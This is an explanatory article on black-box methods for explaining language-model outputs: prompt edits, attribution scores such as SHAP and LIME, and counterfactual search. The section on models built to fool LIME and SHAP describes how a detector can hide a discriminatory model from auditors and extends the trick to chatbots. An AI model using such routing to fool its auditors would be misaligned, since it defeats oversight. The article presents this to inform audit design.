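# Explaining a language model's behaviour without looking inside it

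## What it means to explain a model from its inputs and outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and inspecting these does not directly reveal why the model gave a particular reply. Researchers can instead experiment on the input by changing something in the prompt, running the model again and comparing the replies. An explanation of this kind is a claim about what in the input caused the behaviour, and anyone who can send the model more prompts can test it.

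Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give a small example, which an automated pipeline found. Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number between 0 and 9, and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. When the investigators renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

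These edits show that the error came from parameter names in the prompt that suggest the two ends of a range. They don't show what happened inside the network between reading `max` and writing "9", since two models with quite different internals could react to the renaming in the same way. They also don't show what in the training data gave the names this effect. Gemma may have seen a lot of code in which `min` and `max` really were the limits, but renaming parameters does not test this. Karvonen and colleagues exclude both the network's internal workings and the influence of training data from what they mean by an explanation. They expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important driver, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

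### How much access an investigator has

The renaming experiment only required sending prompts and reading replies. This is black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as designing inputs for a system, querying it and analysing the outputs. With white-box access, an investigator can also examine the model's weights and activations (its internal activity) and retrain it.

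With the most limited black-box access, the investigator receives only text and has to estimate how often something happens by repeating the query many times. Some providers also return token probabilities, so a single query gives the chance of a one-word answer such as "Yes". This helps less with long replies, because the same mistake can be worded in many ways. Terminology varies, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the system's inner workings.

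A further grade of access lets the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this prefill. An investigator can use it to keep the first half of a reply fixed, vary the prompt, and see what still changes in the second half.

Providers have been withdrawing extras such as prefill and token probabilities from their newer models. Anthropic's *migration guide* lists prefill as an error on Claude Fable 5.1, as it already was on Fable 5. On OpenAI's user forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, though this is a user's account, not a statement of company policy. Anthropic also restricts edits to conversations. According to its *Preserved thinking*, accounts opened since 31 August 2026 cannot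 edit the earlier part of a conversation with several recent Claude models and send it back together with the model's encrypted reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic's reason is that people use such edits to extract the reasoning and train rival models on it. An investigator can still run the edited conversation without the reasoning, but the comparison then changes both the conversation and whether the model has its earlier reasoning.

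Many people who need explanations cannot get past these limits. A company that sells a model through an online interface keeps the weights, so outside auditors and firms that build products on the model have only prompts and replies to work with. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that even when the weights are public, methods that use them require deep technical expertise and transfer poorly between model designs.

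Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that it is not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that auditors should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The 2024 paper also notes that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly, which is an advantage over auditing human decisions. A recruiter asked to judge the same candidate thirty times would remember the earlier judgments.

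### The thing to be explained is a rate

A prompt has to be run many times because a language model normally picks its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt produces different replies. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times through GPT-2, a small, early model, and scored the sentiment of each story with a classifier. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, but many stories were still negative. If one story is negative and another, generated without the word, is positive, the deletion may not be the cause, because running the original prompt again might also have produced a positive story.

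So the investigator explains a behaviour rate, the share of repeated responses to one prompt that show the behaviour. Thirty responses only estimate that rate. Suppose that each response shows the behaviour independently with probability *p*. A single response then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the share observed in *n* responses has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. With 10 responses it is 16 points, and with 100 it is 5. Halving it takes four times as many responses. When two prompts are compared, the variances of the two rates add, so at *p* = 0.5 with 30 responses each, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. A shift from 50% to 60% is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. In the renamed-parameters example, the rate fell by 83 points with a standard error of about 7, which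 sampling noise cannot plausibly explain.

Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds with this noise in mind. They count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, count it as making no difference if the rate moved by 15 or less, and discard anything in between. They also investigate only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses. This makes for clear cases but excludes rare failures, which often matter more. A failure that occurs once in a hundred responses will be missing from about three out of four batches of thirty. The formula is also misleading at the extremes. It gives an error of zero for zero occurrences in 30, although a behaviour with a true rate of nearly 10% would still produce such a batch one time in twenty.

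### Three things that go by the name of explanation

A chatbot that answers a question usually adds supporting detail, which people commonly call an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and warn that such text describes why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. It is better called a justification. For `randomNum`, the justification of "2 to 11" is the arithmetic above.

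Explaining why the model gave an answer is different from justifying that answer. The wrong answer shows this best, because "2 to 9" has no sound justification but does have a true explanation, which includes the parameter names. Even when an answer is correct, its justification may not explain why the model gave it. For example, a model might reproduce a memorised result and then write out a flawless derivation that it didn't use to produce the result.

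People also use "explanation" for a description of the mechanism, the steps inside the network that turned this input into that output. An account in terms of the prompt can be a real explanation too, and the philosopher of science Peter Lipton gave a reason why in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). On his causal view, to explain an event is to give its cause, and we can know the cause without knowing what caused it. Otherwise every explanation would require another first, and nobody could explain anything. The parameter names can therefore explain Gemma's error even if we can't explain why they had that effect. But they can't settle questions about the mechanism, such as whether the model at some point computed the right range and then discarded it.

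### Faithful, plausible and useful for prediction

An explanation of why a model gave an answer is faithful if it matches what caused the answer. Suppose someone blames Gemma's mistake on the length of the script. If Gemma makes the same mistake when given only the function, that explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounded reasonable.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and a correct explanation can seem less plausible than a wrong one. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model turned a light comedy into a tale of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Few readers would have guessed that cause, and many would more readily believe that the model tends to write dark endings. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial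 Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings about explanation from philosophy and psychology, observes that an explainer may deliberately choose plausibility over accuracy. If the explainer wants to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing story may work better than the true cause, whereas the person receiving the explanation wants to understand the decision.

Faithfulness is hard to check directly because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Karvonen and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. For example, someone who knows that range-like names cause the error will predict that changing the names to `upper` and `lower` preserves it and changing them to `multiplier` and `offset` removes it, and both predictions are correct.

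Accurate predictions are good evidence that an explanation is faithful, but they don't guarantee it. An explanation that cites only a correlate of the real cause will predict well as long as the two occur together, so the informative inputs are those where one occurs without the other.

### Why this rather than that?

Even a faithful account can fail to answer the question that was asked. *Making a Difference*, a later paper by Lipton, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both are causes, but the two people are asking different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in another year, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than some other country.

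A question of the form "why P rather than Q?" is contrastive. Lipton calls the event that happened (P) the fact and the alternative (Q) the foil, and Miller adopts these terms. Lipton's rule for answering such a question, which *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach* (2018) quotes as the Difference Condition, is to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Miller gives an example of how an answer fails when it ignores the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for either.

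The same is true of Gemma's error. The parameter names explain why it gave 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11. They do much less to explain why it gave 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 10, because a reader who took `max` and `min` for limits could arrive at either. Perhaps the upper limit looks excluded because `Math.random()` never reaches 1, but testing that would need a separate edit. Editing one prompt on one model cannot explain why Gemma makes the mistake and another model does not, or why a prompt that worked last month fails today. Those questions need other comparisons, such as one between the two models.

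Miller goes further and holds that people only ever ask for contrastive explanations, even when they leave the foil unspoken. He argues that people ask about what surprises them, and that the foil is what they had expected. But Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every plain "why?" has a hidden foil, and others analyse contrastive explanations into ordinary ones. Work on language models needs only the narrower claim that an investigator with a stated foil knows which difference to look for, and that finding a difference is far easier than listing every cause of a reply.

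*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes between counterfactual and contrastive explanations, which are easy to confuse. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, while a contrastive one clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The distinction blurs when a system can only answer yes or no, because there is only one other possible outcome, whereas a model that writes free text has many.

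Prompt experiments suit contrastive questions unusually well. Lipton remarks that comparing one patient with another is a substitute for the experiment we would really like to perform, comparing an instance with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. An investigator can't do this with a patient but can come close with a language model, by running the same weights on the same prompt with one feature changed.

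Randomness still limits what a prompt can explain. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a probabilistic hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. The error was more likely than a correct answer on the original prompt, so the names can help explain why a given response contained it. One response in thirty was still wrong on the renamed prompt, and by Sober's standard that prompt cannot explain why the response was wrong rather than right.

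The way investigators count responses can also introduce a foil without their noticing. In the `randomNum` case, a second model answered the same yes-or-no question about each response, which was whether it put the top of the range at or near `max`. Responses that gave the correct range and responses that gave no range both counted as "no", so the foil in the measurement is anything other than this error. The fall from 26 to 1 establishes that the error went away with the names. Explaining why Gemma gave 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11 also requires reading the thirty new responses and counting how many gave 2 to 11.

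## Removing parts of the prompt to see which ones matter

Renaming the parameters of `randomNum` tested one suspected cause. When a prompt is long and nothing in it looks suspicious, an investigator can delete parts of it and see which deletions change the output. The result is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

The investigator first splits the prompt into units, such as tokens, sentences or list items. They then remove one or more units, send the shortened prompt to the model, and convert the reply into a number called the payoff. To study how often a behaviour occurs, they collect several replies to the same shortened prompt and use the fraction that show the behaviour as the payoff. After trying several deletions, they use a formula to convert the payoffs into one score per unit. The main methods differ in which deletions they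 try and which formula they use.

### Deleting one part at a time

Let *N* be the full set of units and *v*(*S*) the payoff when the prompt contains only the units in *S*. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes unit *i*, keeps everything else, and records the change:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A prompt with *n* units needs *n* + 1 versions, counting the original.

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to use a strong cleaning product, and the reply often omits the safety warning. The prompt contains phrase A, "keep it short", and phrase B, "I do this for a living". The model omits the warning in 90% of responses when the prompt has both phrases, in 10% when it has either one alone, and never when it has neither. Leave-one-out gives A and B each a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

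These scores correctly predict that deleting just one phrase from this prompt lowers the omission rate by 80 points. They are not shares of the total, since they add up to 1.6 and the rate is only 0.9. They don't show that either phrase has little effect without the other. Leave-one-out can also miss a cause altogether. If either phrase alone were enough to produce the 90% rate, deleting just one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

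### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to the inputs of a machine-learning model. The idea is to start with nothing, add the units one by one, and record how much the payoff changes when unit *i* joins. The score is the average of that change over every possible order:

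$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*. With two phrases there are only two orders. Adding A raises the rate from 0 to 0.1 if A comes first and from 0.1 to 0.9 if it comes second. A's score is the average of these two increases, 0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.45. B gets the same score.

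The Shapley scores add up to the difference in payoff between the full prompt and the empty one, which is 0.9 here. This property is called efficiency. Two units that always contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry), and a unit that never changes the payoff gets zero (the null-player property). Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the null-player property but not efficiency.

Even so, 0.45 is not the effect of any single edit in the example. Adding or removing A changes the rate by 0.1 or by 0.8, depending on whether B is there. Quite different models can also produce the same Shapley scores:

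| How the phrases work | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in combination | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

A user who knows only that A scored 0.45 can't tell whether deleting A would nearly eliminate the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged. With two phrases, the investigator should report the behaviour's rate for each of the four combinations instead. Scores become useful when there are too many combinations to list, but they are also hardest to check against the underlying rates in those cases.

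### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, tries many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the results. For a prompt, let *z*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if unit *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The simple model is usually linear:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimise an error, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write in a form equivalent to

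$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[v(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The function π gives more importance to versions close to the original prompt, and Ω penalises the number of non-zero weights to keep the explanation short. Each *w*<sub>i</sub> is the score for unit *i*. Kernel SHAP, a common way of computing SHAP scores, minimises the same kind of error but takes π and Ω from game theory, whereas LIME's designers chose theirs by rule of thumb.

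That choice affects the answer. In the cleaning example, if all four versions count equally and Ω is left out, the best-fitting weights are 0.45 for each phrase. As the version without either phrase is given less importance, approaching zero, the weights rise towards 0.8. LIME can therefore agree with Shapley, with leave-one-out or with neither, depending on a setting that the reader of the scores may never see. With equal importance, the linear model also predicts an impossible omission rate of −17.5% when both phrases are missing, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent two phrases that work mainly in combination.

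### Turning a free-text reply into a number

LIME and SHAP were designed for models that output a number or a category. A language model outputs text, so the investigator needs a payoff function that turns each reply into a number. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores each shortened prompt by how closely its reply resembles the reply to the full prompt. It represents each reply by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity between the two replies, which is 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

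With this payoff, investigators don't have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, but it only measures changes in wording. Deleting "keep it short" might double the length of the reply and change most of its words without bringing back the missing safety warning. An investigator who cares about the warning should instead count how many replies include it.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares replies by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent meaning. This handles paraphrases better, but the score still describes the whole reply. The paper also mentions the reply's sentiment as a possible score, which would suit a question like the one about the horrible dog story.

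TokenSHAP also saves queries by testing only each deletion of one token and a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity of the replies when the token is present minus the average when it is absent, rescaled at the end. The Shapley formula differs slightly because it weights combinations by their size. Suppose a behaviour occurs if and only if three phrases are all present. The Shapley formula gives each phrase 1/3. A plain difference of averages over all eight combinations gives each 1/4, so the scores add up to only 3/4 before rescaling. If the method tests only single deletions, it ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out.

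Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared TokenSHAP's estimates with values computed from every combination of tokens. Adding random combinations to the single deletions improved the estimates only when the sample reached about 40% of all combinations. A 20-token prompt would need roughly 420,000 variants to reach that share, so on long prompts the version of TokenSHAP that is practical to run is close to leave-one-out.

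Another test of TokenSHAP was to insert random words into prompts and check whether it gave them low scores. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.017 when the scores were random numbers, and 0.019 when Llama 3, a model from Meta, guessed the importance of each word. Random scores should show no gap on average, so the 0.017 suggests that part of TokenSHAP's 0.033 also comes from something other than importance.

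### Randomness and the Shapley guarantees

The Shapley properties assume that the same input always gives the same payoff. Naudot and colleagues work out which of them still hold when the model's replies vary.

Efficiency fails if the investigator queries the model afresh for every term in the formula. In the cleaning example, the rate for A alone counts positively toward A's score and negatively toward B's, so it cancels when the scores are added, provided both use the same measurement. If the investigator instead measures it twice, finding 4 omissions in 30 responses for A's score and 2 in 30 for B's, the scores add up to 0.93 rather than the correct total of 0.90, even if every other rate is exactly right. Sampling more responses makes such discrepancies smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

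Naudot and colleagues store the result for each combination and reuse it, which restores the efficiency property and reduces the number of queries from about *n* · 2<sup>n</sup> to 2<sup>n</sup>. They point out that this may also make the model look less random than it is. The stored numbers are still samples, and the scores divide up those samples exactly even if the samples are far from the true rates.

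They find that symmetry and the null-player property hold even without storage, but only conditionally. For the null-player property, a unit's score is zero if adding it never changes the measured payoff. With sampled replies, a unit that has no real effect will almost never meet that condition. At a true rate of 90% and 30 responses per prompt, the leave-one-out score of an irrelevant phrase has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Anyone reading a coloured heat map of scores needs to know how large these chance differences are.

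### Long prompts

Testing every combination of units takes a lot of computation, even if the responses are stored. Twenty units have just over a million combinations, and each may need many responses. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) describe this as a major obstacle for inputs with thousands of tokens.

Naudot and colleagues use a sliding window. They calculate Shapley values among a few neighbouring units at a time, keep the rest of the prompt in place, and average each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. With 20 units and a window of 3, this takes at most 144 queries. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives full Shapley values. For window sizes between these, the scores satisfy neither efficiency nor symmetry, and the method never measures the effect of one phrase when a distant one is missing.

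They tested the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, asking it to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. With four to ten symptoms, the stored version agreed most consistently with ordinary Shapley scores, leave-one-out agreed least consistently, and the window fell in between. Because the test compared the methods only with Shapley scores, it shows how well the shortcuts approximate those scores, but not whether any of the scores help a person predict the model's diagnoses.

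Another way to save queries is to use larger units. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) groups tokens into meaningful pieces, such as one requirement in a programming request or one statement in a function. In its example, 200 tokens become 8 pieces, which cuts the number of combinations from 2<sup>200</sup> to 256. The pieces are easier to read than scattered tokens, but a piece-level score would not have isolated the names `max` and `min` within a line of code.

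The FeatureSHAP paper evaluates its tool by inserting irrelevant text into prompts for four code-writing models, keeping only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and measuring the share of total credit the inserted text received. Nonsense sentences received 1% to 5% on average, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. This test is easier than it looks, because if adding a sentence leaves the output unchanged, deleting it does too, so leave-one-out would automatically give it zero. It is also not entirely clear which method was tested, because the paper reports a setting that would restrict FeatureSHAP to single deletions but elsewhere calls the scores exact Shapley values.

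A harder version of the test inserted requirements or code from other prompts. Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the importance of each piece from the prompt and the output, without deleting anything. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted text 1% to 3.5% of the credit on average, and GPT-5-mini gave it 1.4% to 3.1%. FeatureSHAP more often gave exactly zero, but GPT-5-mini had the lower average in three of the eight combinations of model and task. Recognising irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, because a reader who only judges what seems plausible can do it almost as well. A stronger test would use a part of the prompt that looks irrelevant but affects the output, such as the parameter names in `randomNum`.

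### Prompts that nobody would write

Deleting a word often breaks the sentence, and the model's response may then have little to do with the missing word. Deleting the names `max` and `min` would have left code that doesn't run, which is one reason renaming them was a better experiment.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace each token with several others that have similar embeddings. They sample many replies to the original prompt and to each altered one, then check whether replies to the altered prompt differ from the original replies by more than the original replies differ among themselves. This gives an effect size and a *p*-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the swap had no effect. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect,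 though a heat map without *p*-values would still have highlighted them.

Swapping a word and deleting it measure different things, because they compare the original prompt with different alternatives. If "terrible" replaced "horrible" in the request for a dog story, the stories would probably stay as negative, and "horrible" would get a low score. But deleting "horrible" made the stories more positive on average. A low score from Rauba and colleagues' method means that the exact word made little difference, though its meaning may still have mattered a great deal.

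Rauba and colleagues also ranked words by their effect on each of seven models and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They conclude that models are sensitive to different words. Noisy scores would also produce low correlations, though the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became more stable as they took more samples. Comparing two independent runs on the same model would help separate the two explanations. If the models do differ this much, an attribution obtained on one model is weak evidence about another.

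### A proof that some scores cannot answer some questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from attribution scores alone. They consider a model with numerical inputs, called features, such as a credit score. The user wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for instance whether the output rises or falls.

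The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is a reference set of other inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, though Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals.

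Two conditions must also hold. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

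Under these conditions, take any rule for deciding between two possible local behaviours on the basis of the scores. Let its sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case chances of being right when the first or the second behaviour is the true one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, which is right half the time in either case, already reaches this limit.

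If a model has one feature and the baseline is a single point *b*, completeness forces the feature's score to be *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Two such models can match each other at both *x* and *b* even though one is rising at *x* and the other is falling. They get the same score, so we can't tell from the score whether a model is rising or falling at *x*.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained neural networks, because a worst-case guarantee might matter little if trained models were rarely close to the worst case. They used five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradient-based methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

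The theorem as stated doesn't cover deleting phrases from a prompt. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a phrase that is either present or deleted has only two. None of their experiments used text. The cleaning example still shows the same weakness on a small scale. A has a Shapley score of 0.45 in all three kinds of model in the table, but deleting it lowers the rate by 80 points, by 45 points or not at all.

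Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model until the answer is clear. To learn what happens when A is deleted, one deletes A, as leave-one-out does. Broader questions take many more queries. Their example is whether a model's output moves by more than 1% when the inputs change by 5%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs do. By their formula, five queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time for a single feature, and roughly 20,000 are enough for ten features together.

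### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

The theorem concerns an honest model. Slack and colleagues consider a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely on altered inputs, and altered inputs tend to look different from real ones. The company can therefore train a detector and combine two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

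Here *f* is the discriminatory model that makes decisions about real people, and ψ is a harmless model that produces most of the outputs the explanation method receives.

Slack and colleagues built such systems for three datasets, including COMPAS, which has records on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their discriminatory model for COMPAS used only race. In the combined system, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0. LIME's explanations were also misleading for 100% of cases in a dataset on crime in different communities, and for 91% in a German credit dataset, where the discriminatory model used gender.

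SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With one harmless feature as a decoy, the attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. With two decoys, the rate fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data, the two datasets where this was tried. Slack and colleagues attribute the drop to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. The combined system built to fool SHAP also made the same decisions as the discriminatory model on only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for the version aimed at LIME.

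The attack depends on a detector that can reliably tell altered inputs from real ones. When the detector could not do this, LIME and SHAP both correctly identified race as the most important feature. Systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator has some reason to use both. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

Slack and colleagues' experiments used tables of data, but the company in their scenario could try the same trick with a chatbot by placing a detector in front of it to send suspicious prompts to a better-behaved model. Prompts with missing words should be especially easy to spot. An auditor can make detection harder by replacing phrases with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them, so each test prompt reads like something a real user might send. This takes more work per prompt, and the auditor has to choose each replacement.

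## Searching for the smallest change that alters the output

An investigator can look for a counterfactual explanation, one small change to the prompt that would have altered the output, instead of scoring every part of the prompt. Renaming the parameters of `randomNum` is an example. If the investigator has no hypothesis to test, a program can try many small edits to find such a change.

### The nearest input with a different output

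*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing how the model works.

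Let *x* be the original input, *f*(*x*) the model's output and *y*′ the output the investigator wants to reach. The search looks for a new input *x*′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is zero when *x*′ produces the target output. The second is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough.

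This search is similar to training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues could therefore use a standard training algorithm. The algorithm follows gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest, and computing them requires the model's weights. Whoever computes an explanation this way therefore has to look inside the model, although the person who receives it doesn't.

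The formula leaves the distance *d* open, and that choice can decide the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the entrance exam. One student had an above-average prediction, and they searched for the nearest input that would make it exactly average. Three distances gave three answers:

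| How the distance measures a change | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Original student) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared change | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared change, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute change, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so unless the distance measure adjusts for this, even a change to an impossible grade average of −1.6 counts as small. Measuring distance by adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read. Wachter and colleagues prefer this measure as a starting point. Nothing in the network favours one measure over another, because the investigator decides what counts as a small change.

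A very close input can also be useless as an explanation. The same kind of search produces adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible edits to an image that change a classifier's label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

### From tables to text

A good counterfactual for a text has to meet three requirements. It is valid if the model's output does change when someone runs the edited text. It is minimal if the edit is close to the smallest one that would have worked. And the edited text should read like something a person might write, which researchers call fluency. (A fluent edit is plausible as text, but the explanation it offers may still seem implausible.)

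A minimal edit can be either the smallest, meaning no other valid edit changes less, or irreducible, meaning no part of it would have changed the output alone. Deleting three words can be irreducible even when deleting a different single word would also have changed the output.

Wachter and colleagues credit Martens and Provost with an earlier method for text, which removed words from a web page until a classifier no longer labelled it "adult". Removing words can't show how a different word would have affected the label. Later methods used language models to write replacements.

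Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences to produce variations of a new one. Users of the resulting system, *Polyjuice*, can request a type of change, such as a negation, and mark where it should go. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice produces "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one". A filter removes variations that are much less probable than the original according to GPT-2. Crowd workers thought that 76% to 86% of the variations, depending on the dataset, were probably written by native speakers.

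Polyjuice generates variations of a text without using the model under investigation. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, they become explanations only when someone runs them through that model and keeps those that change its output most. This needs only black-box access, but the generator isn't guided towards edits that change the output. Edits that leave the output unchanged can also be informative. In Wu and colleagues' example, replacing "kids" with "no one" gives "It is great for no one", which a sentiment classifier still labels as positive, although an attribution method had marked "kids" as important.

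*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) guides the search with a second model, the editor, trained to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain why a classifier labelled a film review positive, MiCE blanks out part of the review, uses the editor to fill the gaps for the label "negative", and runs the results through the classifier. It uses a binary search to find how much to blank out, keeps the three most promising versions, and edits them again if necessary, stopping once the classifier labels one negative.

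On film reviews, MiCE always found an edit that changed the label, and the edits averaged 17% of the review's length. On multiple-choice reading questions it succeeded 92% of the time, with edits averaging 33%. In one glowing review, changing only the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 switched the classifier's label to "negative". Ross and colleagues then examined 902 small edits and found that MiCE changed numerical ratings unusually often, so the classifier relied on ratings in other reviews too.

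MiCE needs more than black-box access because it uses gradients to decide which words to blank out and label probabilities to rank the edits. An investigator who sees only text could choose words at random and estimate the probabilities from repeated replies. Ross and colleagues tested part of this by choosing words at random while training the editor. On the reading questions, the success rate fell from 92% to 80% and the edits grew to 44% of the text's length. Removing gradients from the search itself could worsen the results further. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) also uses gradients, because searching through edits may be impractical when the input is long and there are many alternative outputs.

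### Fixing the alternative in advance

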